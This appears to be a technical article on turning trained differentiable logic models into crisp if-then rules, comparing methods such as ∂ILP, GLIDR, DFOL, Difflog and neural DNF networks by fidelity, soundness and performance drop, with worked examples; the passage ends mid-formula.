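# Turning soft learned logic into crisp rules, and how far the rules depart from the model

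## Soft rules, crisp rules and how to compare them

Differentiable logic systems are machine-learning models that learn if-then rules, or circuits of logic gates, by the method that trains neural networks, which makes many small adjustments to continuous weights. People build them to get rules that a person can read, check, dispute or hand to other software, rather than the large table of decimal numbers that makes up a trained neural network. But training only produces weights on rules. Someone must convert these weights into yes-or-no choices to get readable rules, and the conversion can change the model's answers.

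The *soft model* is the trained system before any rounding, with continuous weights and graded truth values. *Discretization* turns it into *crisp rules*, a rule set or Boolean circuit in which each condition is either present or absent.

### Rules, Datalog and disjunctive normal form

A rule has a conclusion, its head, and a list of conditions, its body. Take a mail filter that marks a message as junk if it comes from a stranger and contains a link. Logicians write the head first:

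$$\text{junk}(M) \leftarrow \text{stranger}(M) \wedge \text{link}(M)$$

The letter $M$ stands for any message and $\wedge$ means "and". Datalog is a simple language made of such rules. Its conditions can also connect several things, as in

$$\text{junk}(M) \leftarrow \text{sentBy}(M,S) \wedge \text{blocked}(U,S)$$

which makes $M$ junk if some user $U$ has blocked its sender $S$. A Datalog program runs by matching. Wherever the data contain facts that fit all the conditions of some rule, the conclusion becomes a new fact, and the process repeats until nothing new follows. One user who has blocked the sender is enough; fifty more add nothing.

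Two rules with the same head are alternatives. If every case comes down to a fixed list of true-or-false conditions, then the rules for one conclusion amount to a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of several "and" clauses. A DNF for the mail filter might be

$$(\text{stranger} \wedge \text{link}) \vee (\text{payment} \wedge \text{deadline}) \vee (\text{program} \wedge \text{no text})$$

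where the second clause covers messages that demand money by a certain date, and the third covers messages that consist of an attached program and nothing else. Call the clauses A, B and C.

### Why training needs soft rules

Inductive logic programming, the older way to learn rules from examples, can generate many candidate clauses, give each one an on/off flag, and search for a setting under which the clauses that are on yield all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A single mislabelled example can rule out the intended solution. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) made this search continuous to build ∂ILP, one of the early differentiable systems.

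Their reason was that gradient descent tolerates some noise in the labels, because it only has to make the total error small. But it works by calculating how the error would change if a weight changed slightly, and an on/off flag can't change slightly. Flipping the flag makes the error jump, so there is no slope to follow. The designer of such a system therefore replaces the discrete parts with smooth ones, which is called a relaxation.

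Soft logic uses truth values between 0 and 1, and "and" becomes multiplication. If "stranger" has the value 0.9 and "link" has 0.8, the clause has the value 0.72. When every value is exactly 0 or 1, the product gives the same answer as ordinary logic. So do other formulas, such as the smaller of the two values or $\max(0, x+y-1)$. The product's advantage is in training, because with the smaller-of-two formula only the lower value receives any gradient, and with $\max(0, x+y-1)$ neither value does when the two sum to less than 1. Evans and Grefenstette (2017) tried all three on 20 small symbolic problems, and the product consistently did best. The product is still in use. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose soft gates treat their two inputs as independent probabilities, which again makes "and" a product.

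The flags become a weighted mixture. Each candidate clause $i$ gets a trainable number $\theta_i$, and a softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i\, c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the truth value of clause $i$ on the current case. Every candidate clause contributes to every answer in proportion to its weight. If training ends with one weight close to 1, the mixture behaves almost like a single clause, but the formula doesn't guarantee that training will end this way.

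Discretization then selects which parts of the soft rule to keep. *Thresholding* keeps every weight whose size exceeds a cut-off and treats them as equal. *Pruning* sets to zero the weights whose removal barely lowers measured performance. *Argmax selection* keeps only the option with the largest weight at each choice point. Choosing among these methods is partly trial and error. *GLIDR* (2025) describes a rule learner that needs an extraction step to make its soft rules explicit before a symbolic solver can use them. Of the several extraction heuristics tested, none worked best across all rules.

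### Three clauses in a mixture

Suppose training gives the mail filter's clauses A, B and C weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. For each message, the soft model adds the weights of the clauses that hold and outputs "junk" when the sum is above 0.5.

One true clause gives a sum of at most 0.45, which is too little. Any two are enough: A and B give 0.80, A and C give 0.65, and B and C give 0.55. The soft model therefore gives the same yes-or-no answers as the rule "at least two of the three clauses are true". All three clauses count equally in those answers, even though C has less than half the weight of A.

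Argmax selection keeps A and drops B and C. The resulting crisp rule differs from the soft model on two of the eight combinations. When only A holds, the rule outputs "junk", but the soft model scores 0.45 and does not. When B and C hold without A, the soft model scores 0.55 and outputs "junk", but the rule does not.

Thresholding with a low cut-off, say 0.1, keeps all three clauses as alternatives. Now any one clause is enough, and the crisp rules differ from the soft model on the three combinations where exactly one clause holds. A cut-off of 0.4 gives A alone again. A cut-off of 0.3 keeps A and B, which goes wrong when either of them holds by itself. So no cut-off works, and the reason is not a badly chosen number. The crisp rules that do reproduce the soft model are

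$$(A \wedge B) \vee (A \wedge C) \vee (B \wedge C)$$

and none of these three conjunctions was among the candidates. The mixture built them by addition. A procedure that only selects from the candidate list cannot find them.

Argmax selection would be exact with slightly different weights, such as 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, because clause A would then pass the 0.5 threshold alone and the other two clauses together would not. It is exact for any single mixture of this kind in which one weight exceeds one half, provided each clause is either true or false. It may not be exact when one mixture passes graded values to the next. The problem also arises outside the mail filter example, as Rüttgers and colleagues show by constructing a soft logic gate whose largest weight is on "A" even though its outputs are closest to those of "A or B".

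### Performance and fidelity

The most common comparison is the *performance drop*, the soft model's score on the task minus the crisp rules' score. Researchers who study logic gate networks call it the discretization gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses the labels "soft" and "discrete" for the two ways of evaluating the same trained network. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, defines the gap as the change in expected task loss when the argmax network replaces the soft one, and points out that it can be positive or negative, since crisp rules sometimes score better than the model they came from.

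*Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the crisp rules and the soft model give the same answer, and the *fidelity gap* is the share on which they differ. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* treats fidelity and accuracy as two measurements on the same test dataset. Fidelity needs no labels because it compares the rules with the model, right or wrong, whereas accuracy compares them with the truth. *NN2Rules* (2022), a method for extracting rule lists from ordinary neural networks, reports both measures. Its full list breaks the network down completely and has 100% fidelity, while a shorter, more readable subset has lower fidelity and is slightly less accurate than the network. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) cautions that rules can match a model's predictions without matching its decision process.

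The mail filter shows that a crisp rule can depart from the soft model and still be just as accurate. Suppose that in a mailbox of 1,000 messages, 40 satisfy only clause A and 20 satisfy B and C but not A. The soft model and the crisp rule "A" differ only on these 60 messages, so fidelity is 94%. (Counting the eight combinations equally would give 75%, because fidelity depends on which inputs occur and how often.) Suppose also that 30 of the 40 are junk, as are all of the 20. Of the 60 messages, the soft model classifies 10 + 20 correctly and the crisp rule 30 + 0, so their accuracy is the same. If 35 of the 40 were junk, the crisp rule would be more accurate, with 35 correct to the soft model's 25.

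The arithmetic generalizes. For two yes-or-no classifiers, let $a$ be the share of cases that only the soft model gets right and $b$ the share that only the crisp rules get right. If two binary answers differ, exactly one of them is correct, so

$$\text{fidelity gap} = a + b, \qquad \text{accuracy drop} = a - b$$

The gap is therefore at least as large as the drop, and it can be much larger when $a$ and $b$ cancel. Whenever the soft model and the crisp rules disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the gap cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For example, the two might each be 90% accurate on 100 cases. If the soft model is wrong on cases 1 to 10 and the crisp rules are wrong on cases 11 to 20, they disagree on 20% of cases with no drop in accuracy. If both are wrong on the same ten cases, they never disagree, even though their accuracies are the same as before.

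Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a general form of this upper limit. If a baseline classifier has error rate $R$ and a competitor's error rate is at most $R + \varepsilon$, the two conflict on at most $2R + \varepsilon$ of the cases. In an example that reaches the limit, four linear classifiers each misclassify 25 of 100 points, and any two of them differ on 50. In experiments on real records of criminal reoffending, they found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but contradicted it on over 17% of individuals. They searched for the competitor that conflicted most, so the figure shows how much models of similar accuracy can disagree, not how much disagreement discretization usually causes.

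Cancellation also hides changes in compressed language models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared large language models with compressed copies of themselves, including copies that stored the weights at lower numerical precision. Even where accuracy stayed about the same, answers had flipped from right to wrong and from wrong to right in similar proportion. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) lists further studies with the same pattern. In one of them, Rababah and colleagues followed models from 8 bits per weight down to 2 and found that their behaviour diverged at moderate compression while accuracy still looked intact. This kind of compression rounds numbers and produces no rules, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to logic systems, but the method of counting flips in each direction does.

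Many papers on rule learning report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that the classifier finds. With TP true positives and E errors, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + E), and the related Jaccard score is TP/(TP + E). Both ignore the negatives that a classifier correctly leaves alone, so a fall in either score can be much larger than the loss of fidelity. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages are junk. The soft model flags exactly those ten, and the crisp rules flag five of them and nothing else. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and Jaccard from 1 to 0.5, yet the model and the rules disagree on only five messages, or 0.5%. Taking the 33-point fall in F1 as a minimum for the disagreement would overstate it by a factor of more than sixty. Any change in F1 proves that some answers changed, but the underlying counts are needed to find out how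 many. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) uses F1 to report how much performance soft DNF models lose when they are thresholded, so its figures don't measure the share of answers that changed.

### Soundness and completeness

Fidelity measured on a sample does not cover inputs outside that sample. *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) uses definitions that cover every input. Here $T_R(D)$ is the set of facts that the rules derive from a dataset $D$, and $T_M(D)$ is the set that the model predicts from it. The rules are *sound* if $T_R(D) \subseteq T_M(D)$ for every possible $D$, meaning that the model predicts everything they derive. They are *complete* if $T_M(D) \subseteq T_R(D)$ for every $D$, meaning that they derive everything the model predicts. Rules that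 are both sound and complete are *faithful*. (Some authors use "completeness" to mean fidelity instead.) Soundness in this sense is relative to the model, so a sound rule can still be false about the world if the model is wrong in the same way.

Their medical example illustrates both failures. In the data, fever indicates both flu and tuberculosis, Alice has a fever and has been in contact with Bob, and Bob has a flu diagnosis. The model predicts flu for Alice. The rule "diagnose any disease that one of the patient's symptoms indicates" derives flu, but it is unsound because it also derives tuberculosis, which the model did not predict. A rule set that did not derive Alice's flu would be incomplete, and a doctor who consulted it would find no explanation for the prediction. A rule that also requires contact with someone who has the same diagnosis derives flu but not tuberculosis.

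The three mail clauses have only eight possible inputs, so listing every input is enough to check both properties. Baugh and colleagues do the same for the nodes of their soft DNF models, using a truth table that shows a node's output for every combination of true and false inputs.

| Crisp rules | Combinations on which they differ from the soft model | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 8 | no | no |
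| A or B | 2 of 8 | no | yes |
| A or B or C | 3 of 8 | no | yes |
| A and B | 2 of 8 | yes | no |
| A and B and C | 3 of 8 | yes | no |
| any two of the three | 0 of 8 | yes | yes |

Three of these rule sets each differ from the soft model on two combinations, so a count of disagreements ranks them equal. But "A and B" only misses junk that the soft model would catch, "A or B" only flags messages that the soft model would keep, and "A" does both. Of the three, only "A and B" suits someone who needs the filter never to discard a message that the soft model would keep.

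Faithful rules have 100% fidelity on any sample and no performance drop on any metric computed from the yes-or-no answers. But 100% fidelity on a sample does not prove that rules are faithful. In a mailbox where no message ever satisfies exactly one clause, "A or B or C" matches the soft model every time. The rule is still unsound, and it will disagree with the model on the first message from a stranger with a link and nothing else suspicious. Relational data allows infinitely many datasets, so no one can check them all, and only a proof can establish soundness or completeness. For a long time, few people attempted one. In *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik observed that researchers often claimed without justification that extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" a model, and usually judged the rules by reading them.

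## Selecting clauses in differentiable inductive logic programming

∂ILP, the 2017 system of Evans and Grefenstette, discretizes its weights in a single thresholding step. Later systems follow the same general plan but choose their rules differently. Some still use only the weights, while others generate many candidate rules from the weights and keep the ones that fit the data. Selecting by fit can produce better rules that describe the soft model less accurately.

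### From a template to a soft program

In one ∂ILP task, the system learns which numbers are even. Its background facts are zero(0) and a chain from succ(0,1) to succ(9,10), where succ(X,Y) means that Y comes directly after X. The even numbers up to 10 are positive examples, and the odd ones are negative examples. The user supplies a template that sets the helper predicates the program may invent, the number of extra variables in each clause, whether a clause may refer to learned predicates, and the number $T$ of inference steps.

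The system then writes out every clause that fits the template. Each body has exactly two conditions (possibly the same one twice), and no clause may mention a particular number. One correct program among the candidates is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{even}(X) &\leftarrow \text{zero}(X)\\
\text{even}(X) &\leftarrow \text{even}(Y) \wedge \text{pred}(Y,X)\\
\text{pred}(X,Y) &\leftarrow \text{succ}(X,Z) \wedge \text{succ}(Z,Y)
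\end{aligned}$$

where the invented predicate "pred" means that the second number is two more than the first.

Each learned predicate is defined by up to two clauses, and each weight applies to a pair of clauses. With 30 candidates for the first clause and 40 for the second, the softmax for one predicate covers 1,200 weights. Evans and Grefenstette also tried weighting single clauses, which took much less memory but performed far worse on their tasks.

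Inference starts with the value 1 for every background fact and 0 for everything else. In each step, a clause gives its conclusion the product of the values of its two conditions. If several choices of the extra variable work, the best one counts. A pair of clauses takes the larger of its two values, and the system averages over all pairs by weight. If this average is $b$ and the conclusion already has the value $a$, the new value is

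$$a' = a + b - ab.$$

After $T$ steps the system compares the values with the labels, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. Training repeats this 6,000 times.

The update formula can give a clause with a small weight a large effect over several steps. Suppose the pairs containing a clause have a total weight of $w$, the background facts satisfy its body, and nothing else supports its conclusion. The clause then contributes $w$ again in every step, and after $T$ steps the conclusion has the value $1-(1-w)^T$. For $w = 0.12$, this is 0.12 after one step, 0.47 after five and 0.54 after six. So a clause with 12% of the weight can be enough for a "yes" if the model runs for enough steps.

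### Reading the program off the weights

To extract a program, Evans and Grefenstette keep all clauses with a softmax weight above 0.1, a cut-off they call arbitrary. By the formula above, if values over 0.5 count as "yes", a clause of that simple kind is enough by itself to produce a "yes" when $w > 1 - 2^{-1/T}$. This threshold is 0.50 for one step, 0.16 for four, 0.11 for six and 0.07 for ten. A cut-off of 0.1 therefore roughly suits a model that runs for six or seven steps, but keeps too many clauses from a shorter run and too few from a longer one. Conclusions that depend on a chain of clauses appear later and have fewer steps left to build up, so one cut-off may not suit a whole program.

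The cut-off is also ambiguous, because it is described as applying to clauses, but the weights belong to pairs of clauses. Suppose a correct clause occurs in ten pairs with a weight of 0.09 each, because its ten partners never apply to the training data and nothing favours one over another. Together these pairs hold 90% of the total weight, but none of them passes 0.1, so applying the cut-off to pairs would drop the clause. Adding up the weights for each clause first would keep it.

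Neither problem arises when one pair has nearly all the weight. Evans and Grefenstette check for this with the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one pair has all the weight and highest when all pairs have equal weight. On tasks without labelling errors, they report zero entropy except in runs that got stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves. When the entropy is zero, a cut-off and argmax select the same program, and the soft model computes exactly what that program derives in $T$ steps.

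The crisp rules can still depart from the soft model because the model stops after $T$ steps, while a Datalog program runs until nothing new follows. The program for even numbers derives even(0) in its first step and one more even number in each later step, so it derives even(20) in step 11. A soft model with $T = 6$ gives even(20) the value 0. The crisp rules are therefore unsound relative to this model, although they are right about arithmetic. Running the model for more steps on larger inputs removes the difference. Evans and Grefenstette point out that a program learned from the numbers 0 to 6 can recognize multiples of three of any size. This is true of the crisp program, but it is true of the soft model only if $T$ grows with the numbers.

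Weights are more likely to stay spread out when some labels are wrong. In a test on six tasks, Evans and Grefenstette swapped a growing share of positive and negative examples. With 5% of the labels wrong, the mean squared error was still zero to three decimals on every task. With 30% wrong, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.43. They also found that the entropy sometimes falls again as the share of wrong labels approaches 100%. If every label in the even-number task is reversed, the system learns a clean rule for odd numbers. Low entropy is therefore good evidence that the program matches the model, but not that either has learned the intended concept. The error figures describe the soft model, which may cope with noise by averaging several clauses. As with the mixture of three mail clauses, that average may not match any selection from the candidates.

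The success rates also measure the soft model. Evans and Grefenstette ran each of 20 tasks 200 times from random starting weights and counted a run as successful if the mean squared error on new data was below 0.0001. Eleven tasks succeeded in every run, one version of the even-number task in 48.5% of runs, and the multiples-of-three task in 10%. An error this small means that nearly all the soft answers are close to 0 or 1, but the weights may not be, because two clauses that agree on the test data can share the weight equally without causing any error. The cut-off would keep both clauses, and one of them might give wrong answers on other data.

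### Choosing each condition separately

*GLIDR* puts its weights on single conditions. Each rule has a fixed number of variables, and each pair of variables forms a slot, so the four variables used in the main experiments give six slots. Each slot has its own softmax over all the relations in the data, their inverses, and an "always true" option that leaves the slot empty.

The reported experiments extract rules by top-p selection, which takes the relations with the largest weights until their combined share reaches $p$, and joins them with "or". If "always true" is among them, the slot stays empty. The experiments use $p = 0.25$. On the usual definition of top-p, if the largest weight is at least a quarter of the total, its relation is selected alone, as in argmax selection, so an "or" indicates widely spread weights.

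One extracted rule shows what can go wrong when the slots are rounded one at a time:

$$\text{niece}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{niece}(X,Z) \wedge (\text{aunt}(Y,X) \vee \text{uncle}(Y,X)) \wedge \text{brother}(Y,Z)$$

In this rule, $X$ is the niece of $Y$ if $X$ is the niece of some $Z$, $Y$ is an aunt or uncle of $X$, and $Y$ is a brother of $Z$. The last condition requires $Y$ to be a man, so the "aunt" option has no effect. *GLIDR* interprets the rule as a compromise between one rule for uncles and another for aunts. A reader could easily mistake the crisp version for a rule that covers both.

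Since no single heuristic suited every rule, *GLIDR* suggests searching over possible extractions. *ANDRE* (2026) gives each possible condition three weights, one for including it, one for including its negation and one for leaving it out. Picking the option with the largest weight could then settle each condition without a separate cut-off. *ANDRE* reports better rule extraction than earlier differentiable systems, including on data with noisy labels.

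### Keeping the rules that fit the data

Selecting rules by their weights alone may yield a false rule, so Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics*, test each candidate against known facts. Their system, DFOL, learns a matrix with one row for each rule and one column for each possible condition. Training pushes the weights in each row to sum to one, and a smooth step function makes the soft rule apply when the weights of the true conditions add up to about one.

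For extraction, they apply 21 cut-offs, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, to every row. Each cut-off produces a rule with the conditions whose weights exceed it. An illustrative row in their appendix has these weights:

| Condition | p(Y,X) | p(Y,Z) | p(X,Z) | p(Z,X) | p(Z,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0 gives a rule with four conditions, and 0.05 gives one with two, p(Y,X) and p(Y,Z). Every cut-off from 0.10 to 0.80 leaves only p(Y,X). Which of these three rules from the same row enter the program depends on the data.

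The test is precision, which measures how often a rule's conclusion is a known fact when known facts satisfy its conditions. On small logic tasks, Gao and colleagues require a precision of 1. On larger knowledge bases they accept 0.3, because many true facts are missing and a good rule can therefore have low precision. They call the rules that pass "sound", meaning sound with respect to the data, since the test does not use the soft model's predictions.

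Suppose a soft model flags 120 of 1,000 cases, 90 of them correctly, and misses 10 others it should have flagged. One candidate rule reproduces the model's answers exactly, so its precision is 0.75, and a filter that requires a precision of 1 rejects it. A lower cut-off on the same row gives a longer rule with one more condition. This rule passes the filter because it matches 88 of the 90 correct cases and none of the 30 wrong ones. It is more accurate than the model (98.8% compared with 96%), but it disagrees with the model on 32 cases, more than a quarter of the number the model flags. Someone who took the longer rule as an explanation of the model would believe that the model's answers depend on the added condition, when they do not.

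The filter can also keep a rule that the soft model barely uses. With a cut-off of 0, some tiny weights may become a rule that happens to be true, and the program then derives facts that the model does not predict. None of this is a fault if the aim is to find good rules. The rules would explain the model better, though, if the filter compared each rule's conclusions with the model's predictions instead of the known facts. In the example, the rule that reproduces the model would then have a precision of 1.

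DFOL also departs from its soft model by collecting rules during training. Every few rounds, the system extracts the rules that pass the test and adds them to the program. A penalty then pushes the rows of the matrix away from these rules, so that further training finds different ones. The finished program can therefore contain rules that the final network has moved away from. The programs derived all positive test examples in 20 of 22 benchmarks, and the system ran out of memory on the other two. These results do not measure how often the programs agree with the network.

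*Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of extraction in NeurRL, which learns rules about time series. NeurRL has several layers of soft conjunctions, and the method multiplies their weight matrices to get one weight per condition. But each layer also applies a threshold, which the multiplication leaves out. Suppose one first-layer node combines A and B with weights of 0.5 each, another passes C on unchanged, and a node in the next layer combines these two with weights of 0.5 each. The network outputs 1 if A, B and C are all true and 0 otherwise, so all three conditions are equally necessary. But the product gives A and B weights of 0.25 each and C a weight of 0.5. A cut-off of 0.3 therefore leaves the rule "C", while a cut-off of 0.2 gives the right rule. Since the method tries several cut-offs, both rules can become candidates,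 and it again chooses between them by their precision on the data.

### Using the weights only to guide a search

*Synthesizing Datalog Programs Using Numerical Relaxation*, by Si, Raghothaman and colleagues (2019), describes Difflog, a system that is not designed to preserve the soft model. Difflog starts from a large set of candidate Datalog rules and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The value of a derivation is the product of the weights of its rules, with each weight counted every time its rule is used. The value of a conclusion is that of its highest-valued derivation. For example, if two rules have weights of 0.8 and 0.6, a derivation that uses only the first rule, once, has a value of 0.8, and a derivation that uses each rule once has a value of 0.48.

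Si and colleagues state a theorem for the case where each conclusion takes the value of its best derivation. That value is above zero exactly when the conclusion follows, in ordinary Datalog, from the rules with weights above zero. Keeping all these rules therefore matches the model's predictions if any positive value counts as a prediction. In practice this cut-off is too low, because a rule with a weight of 0.001 counts as fully present. With a higher cut-off, the theorem no longer guarantees a match.

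Difflog tries to extract a program after each adjustment of the weights. It finds the best derivation of every labelled conclusion that the candidate rules can produce. It collects the rules used to derive the wanted conclusions in one set and those used to derive the unwanted ones in another. If the two sets have no rule in common, the first set becomes a candidate program. Difflog runs this program as ordinary Datalog and returns it only if it derives every wanted conclusion and no unwanted one. Otherwise the search continues.

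The final check is necessary even when the two sets are separate. An unwanted conclusion may have its best derivation through rules in the second set and a weaker one through rules in the first, and removing the second set leaves the weaker one in place.

The check runs after every adjustment, so the search can stop long before the weights settle. Si and colleagues list 20 benchmarks that took more than a second to solve with either Difflog or an earlier search program, and Difflog needed a single iteration for eight of them. The soft model is hardly trained at that point, but the program's agreement with it doesn't matter because the guarantee concerns the labelled examples.

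*XLOG* (2026) describes a system that runs logic programs on graphics processors and uses a similar check. Its differentiable component admits a rule only if the rule derives every positive training example and no negative one. The rule must also pass several other tests, including a minimum F1 score on held-out examples. Such strict checks bring back the sensitivity to wrong labels that soft rules were meant to avoid. A lower precision threshold, like the 0.3 that DFOL uses on knowledge bases, avoids this but admits more false rules.

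### Soft and crisp scores side by side

Researchers need to score both the soft model and the extracted program from each run to find out how often the first succeeds and the second fails. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space* (Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk, 2022) reports the number of runs that reach a low loss (a small training error) separately from the number that produce correct solutions. Totals like these give only the minimum share of runs that succeed as soft models but fail as programs. For example, if 60% of runs reach a low loss and 50% end with a correct program, that share is at least 10%.

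Purgał and colleagues tested whether ∂ILP could learn the length of a list without a template tailored to the task. Evans and Grefenstette had reported a low error in 92.5% of runs with a tailored template. With general templates, Purgał and colleagues found that no runs reached a low loss or produced a correct solution. Clause selection can't be the cause, since training had already failed. The result also means that the 92.5% depended heavily on how much information the tailored template supplied. Purgał and colleagues' own system, which gives weights to single conditions and invents many helper predicates, solved a hard version of divisibility by five in 61% of runs.

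More recent work compares the average scores of soft models with those of their crisp rules. *GLIDR* uses knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts that each link two things. The model is given a fact with one end missing and ranks all possible answers. Hits@1 is the share of queries for which the right answer ranks first. For NeurRL, Gao and colleagues report classification accuracy on 13 time-series datasets.

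| System and data | Measure | Soft model | Crisp rules | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDR, Family | Hits@1 | 93.2% | 68.4% | 24.8 points |
| GLIDR, UMLS (medical concepts) | Hits@1 | 87.8% | 71.2% | 16.6 points |
| GLIDR, Kinships | Hits@1 | 73.5% | 61.7% | 11.8 points |
| NeurRL, Lighting7 | accuracy | 87.8% | 73.7% | 14.1 points |
| NeurRL, OSU leaf | accuracy | 84.9% | 84.4% | 0.5 points |
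| NeurRL, ItalyPow.Dem. | accuracy | 92.3% | 92.6% | −0.3 points |
| NeurRL, mean of 13 | accuracy | 89.1% | 84.2% | 4.9 points |

The GLIDR figures are averages over ten runs. On the Family data, the standard deviation across runs was 0.7 points for the soft model and 4.8 for the crisp rules, so models that perform almost equally well can yield rules of quite different quality.

Some of the drop may come from ties. Crisp rules give many possible answers the same score, and *GLIDR* breaks ties at random, so a right answer can lose first place even though the rules derive it. Ties should matter less when the right answer only has to be in the top ten. But on Family, the share of right answers in the top ten also fell, from 95.6% to 72.4%, which suggests that the rules fail to derive many correct answers.

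The GLIDR rules are also not completely crisp in this test. Each relation has eight rules, and a weighted sum of their scores produces the ranking. GLIDR evaluates the rules with its own inference method. If a rule's conditions form a loop, this method may accept a case that exact logic would reject, so a symbolic solver could give different results from those in the table.

For NeurRL, the true drop may be larger than the table shows, because Gao and colleagues select the candidate rules with the highest precision on the test data. This gives the crisp rules an advantage that the network doesn't have, yet the network still scored higher on 12 of the 13 collections.

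If both accuracies were measured on the same test cases, they also bound the fidelity gap described earlier. For Lighting7, the rules and the network disagree on between 14.1% and 38.5% of cases. For ItalyPow.Dem., where the scores are almost equal, they disagree on between 0.3% and 15.1%.

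## Rounding the weights of soft conjunctions and disjunctions

A neural DNF model is a two-layer neural network with no list of candidate clauses. Each soft conjunction has a weight on every possible condition, and each soft disjunction has a weight on every conjunction. Cingillioglu and Russo (2021) introduced the design in *pix2rule*, and Kexin Gu Baugh and various co-authors have since measured how much rounding the weights reduces its performance. Much of the loss occurs because, as in the mail filter, a weighted sum can encode "any two of these three", which no single clause can express.

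### How a weighted sum acts as "and"

In these networks, 1 means true and −1 means false, so changing the sign negates a condition. A node with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$ computes

$$y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and an output above 0 counts as true. A positive weight stands for a condition, a negative weight for its negation, and a zero weight leaves the condition out. The node is a conjunction if $\delta = 1$ and a disjunction if $\delta = -1$.

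The bias $\beta$ makes the sum behave like "and". Suppose a node has $n$ weights, all of size $w$. If every condition is met, the weighted sum is $nw$. If one condition fails, its contribution changes from $w$ to $-w$, and the sum falls to $(n-2)w$. Adding a bias of $w - nw$ turns these totals into $w$ and $-w$, so the node is true only when every condition is met. Training doesn't keep the weights equal, so the formula uses the largest weight in place of $w$.

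Cingillioglu and Russo chose a sum over the usual product because a product of many values below 1 is close to zero and leaves almost no gradient for training. They also start with $\delta$ near zero and raise it gradually, so that the network can start learning before the logic takes full effect.

Unequal weights change what the node computes. If every input is exactly 1 or −1, the total inside the tanh simplifies to

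$$\max_i |w_i| \;-\; 2\sum_{i\ \text{unmet}} |w_i|$$

A soft conjunction is therefore true exactly when the weights of its unmet conditions add up to less than half of its largest weight, so it can stay true when a low-weight condition fails. Similarly, a soft disjunction is true exactly when the weights of its met conditions add up to more than half of its largest weight, so meeting only a low-weight condition may not make it true.

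### From weights to rules

Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, convert a trained network into rules in four stages:

1. Pruning starts with the disjunctions and then moves on to the conjunctions.
2. Fine-tuning retrains the remaining weights.
3. Thresholding tries a range of cut-offs and changes the weights it keeps to 6 or −6.
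4. Extraction writes each node as a rule.

Rounding the remaining weights to ±6 makes the outputs practically 1 or −1, because tanh(6) is about 0.99999. It also makes all the remaining conditions equally important. If $k$ conditions are unmet, the total inside the tanh is $6(1-2k)$, which is 6 when $k = 0$ and −6 or lower otherwise, so the node acts as an ordinary conjunction. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) prove in *Neural DNF-MT* that such a node and its rule always have the same truth value if the inputs are strictly true or false. Any difference between the rules and the soft model then comes from the stages before extraction.

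The 2023 pipeline chooses the cut-off that performs best on validation data. Like DFOL's precision test, this choice does not depend on agreement with the soft model, so the crisp rules can be more accurate than the model.

In their 2021 experiments on graphs, Cingillioglu and Russo trained networks to decide whether a graph contains any of several hidden patterns. Each pattern amounts to a clause with about 7 conditions in the easy version, 37 in the medium one and 51 in the hard one. With clean data, the soft models had a median test accuracy of 1.00 in all three versions, and the crisp rules had 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99. Cingillioglu and Russo then flipped 15% of the truth values in the training inputs. In the easy version, the soft model's accuracy fell to about 0.89, but the crisp rules still reached 1.00, so the two must give different answers in roughly a tenth of the test cases. Their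 explanation for the rules' higher accuracy is that pruning and thresholding, which they checked against noise-free validation data, removed incorrect weights. With 30% noise, rounding raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.99 in the medium version but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.74 in the hard one.

### One node, three rules

Baugh and colleagues illustrate the main problem in their 2025 paper on disentanglement with a trained conjunction whose weights are

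$$w = [-6,\ -2,\ -2,\ 2,\ -6]$$

The node's conditions are "not $a_1$", "not $a_2$", "not $a_3$", "$a_4$" and "not $a_5$". The limit on unmet weight is 3, half of the largest weight. If $a_1$ or $a_5$ is true, the unmet weight is at least 6 and the node is false. One unmet condition among the other three adds 2, which is within the limit, but two add 4, which exceeds it. So the node is true when $a_1$ and $a_5$ are false and at least two of the other three conditions hold, which happens for 4 of the 32 possible inputs.

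Thresholding has only two useful options. A cut-off below 2 keeps all five conditions, and a cut-off between 2 and 6 keeps only the two with large weights.

| Crisp rules | Inputs on which they hold | Of the node's 4 inputs, missed | Inputs wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five conditions | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| only "not $a_1$" and "not $a_5$" | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| three rules together | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The three rules in the last row are

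$$\begin{aligned}
c &\leftarrow \neg a_1 \wedge \neg a_3 \wedge a_4 \wedge \neg a_5\\
c &\leftarrow \neg a_1 \wedge \neg a_2 \wedge a_4 \wedge \neg a_5\\
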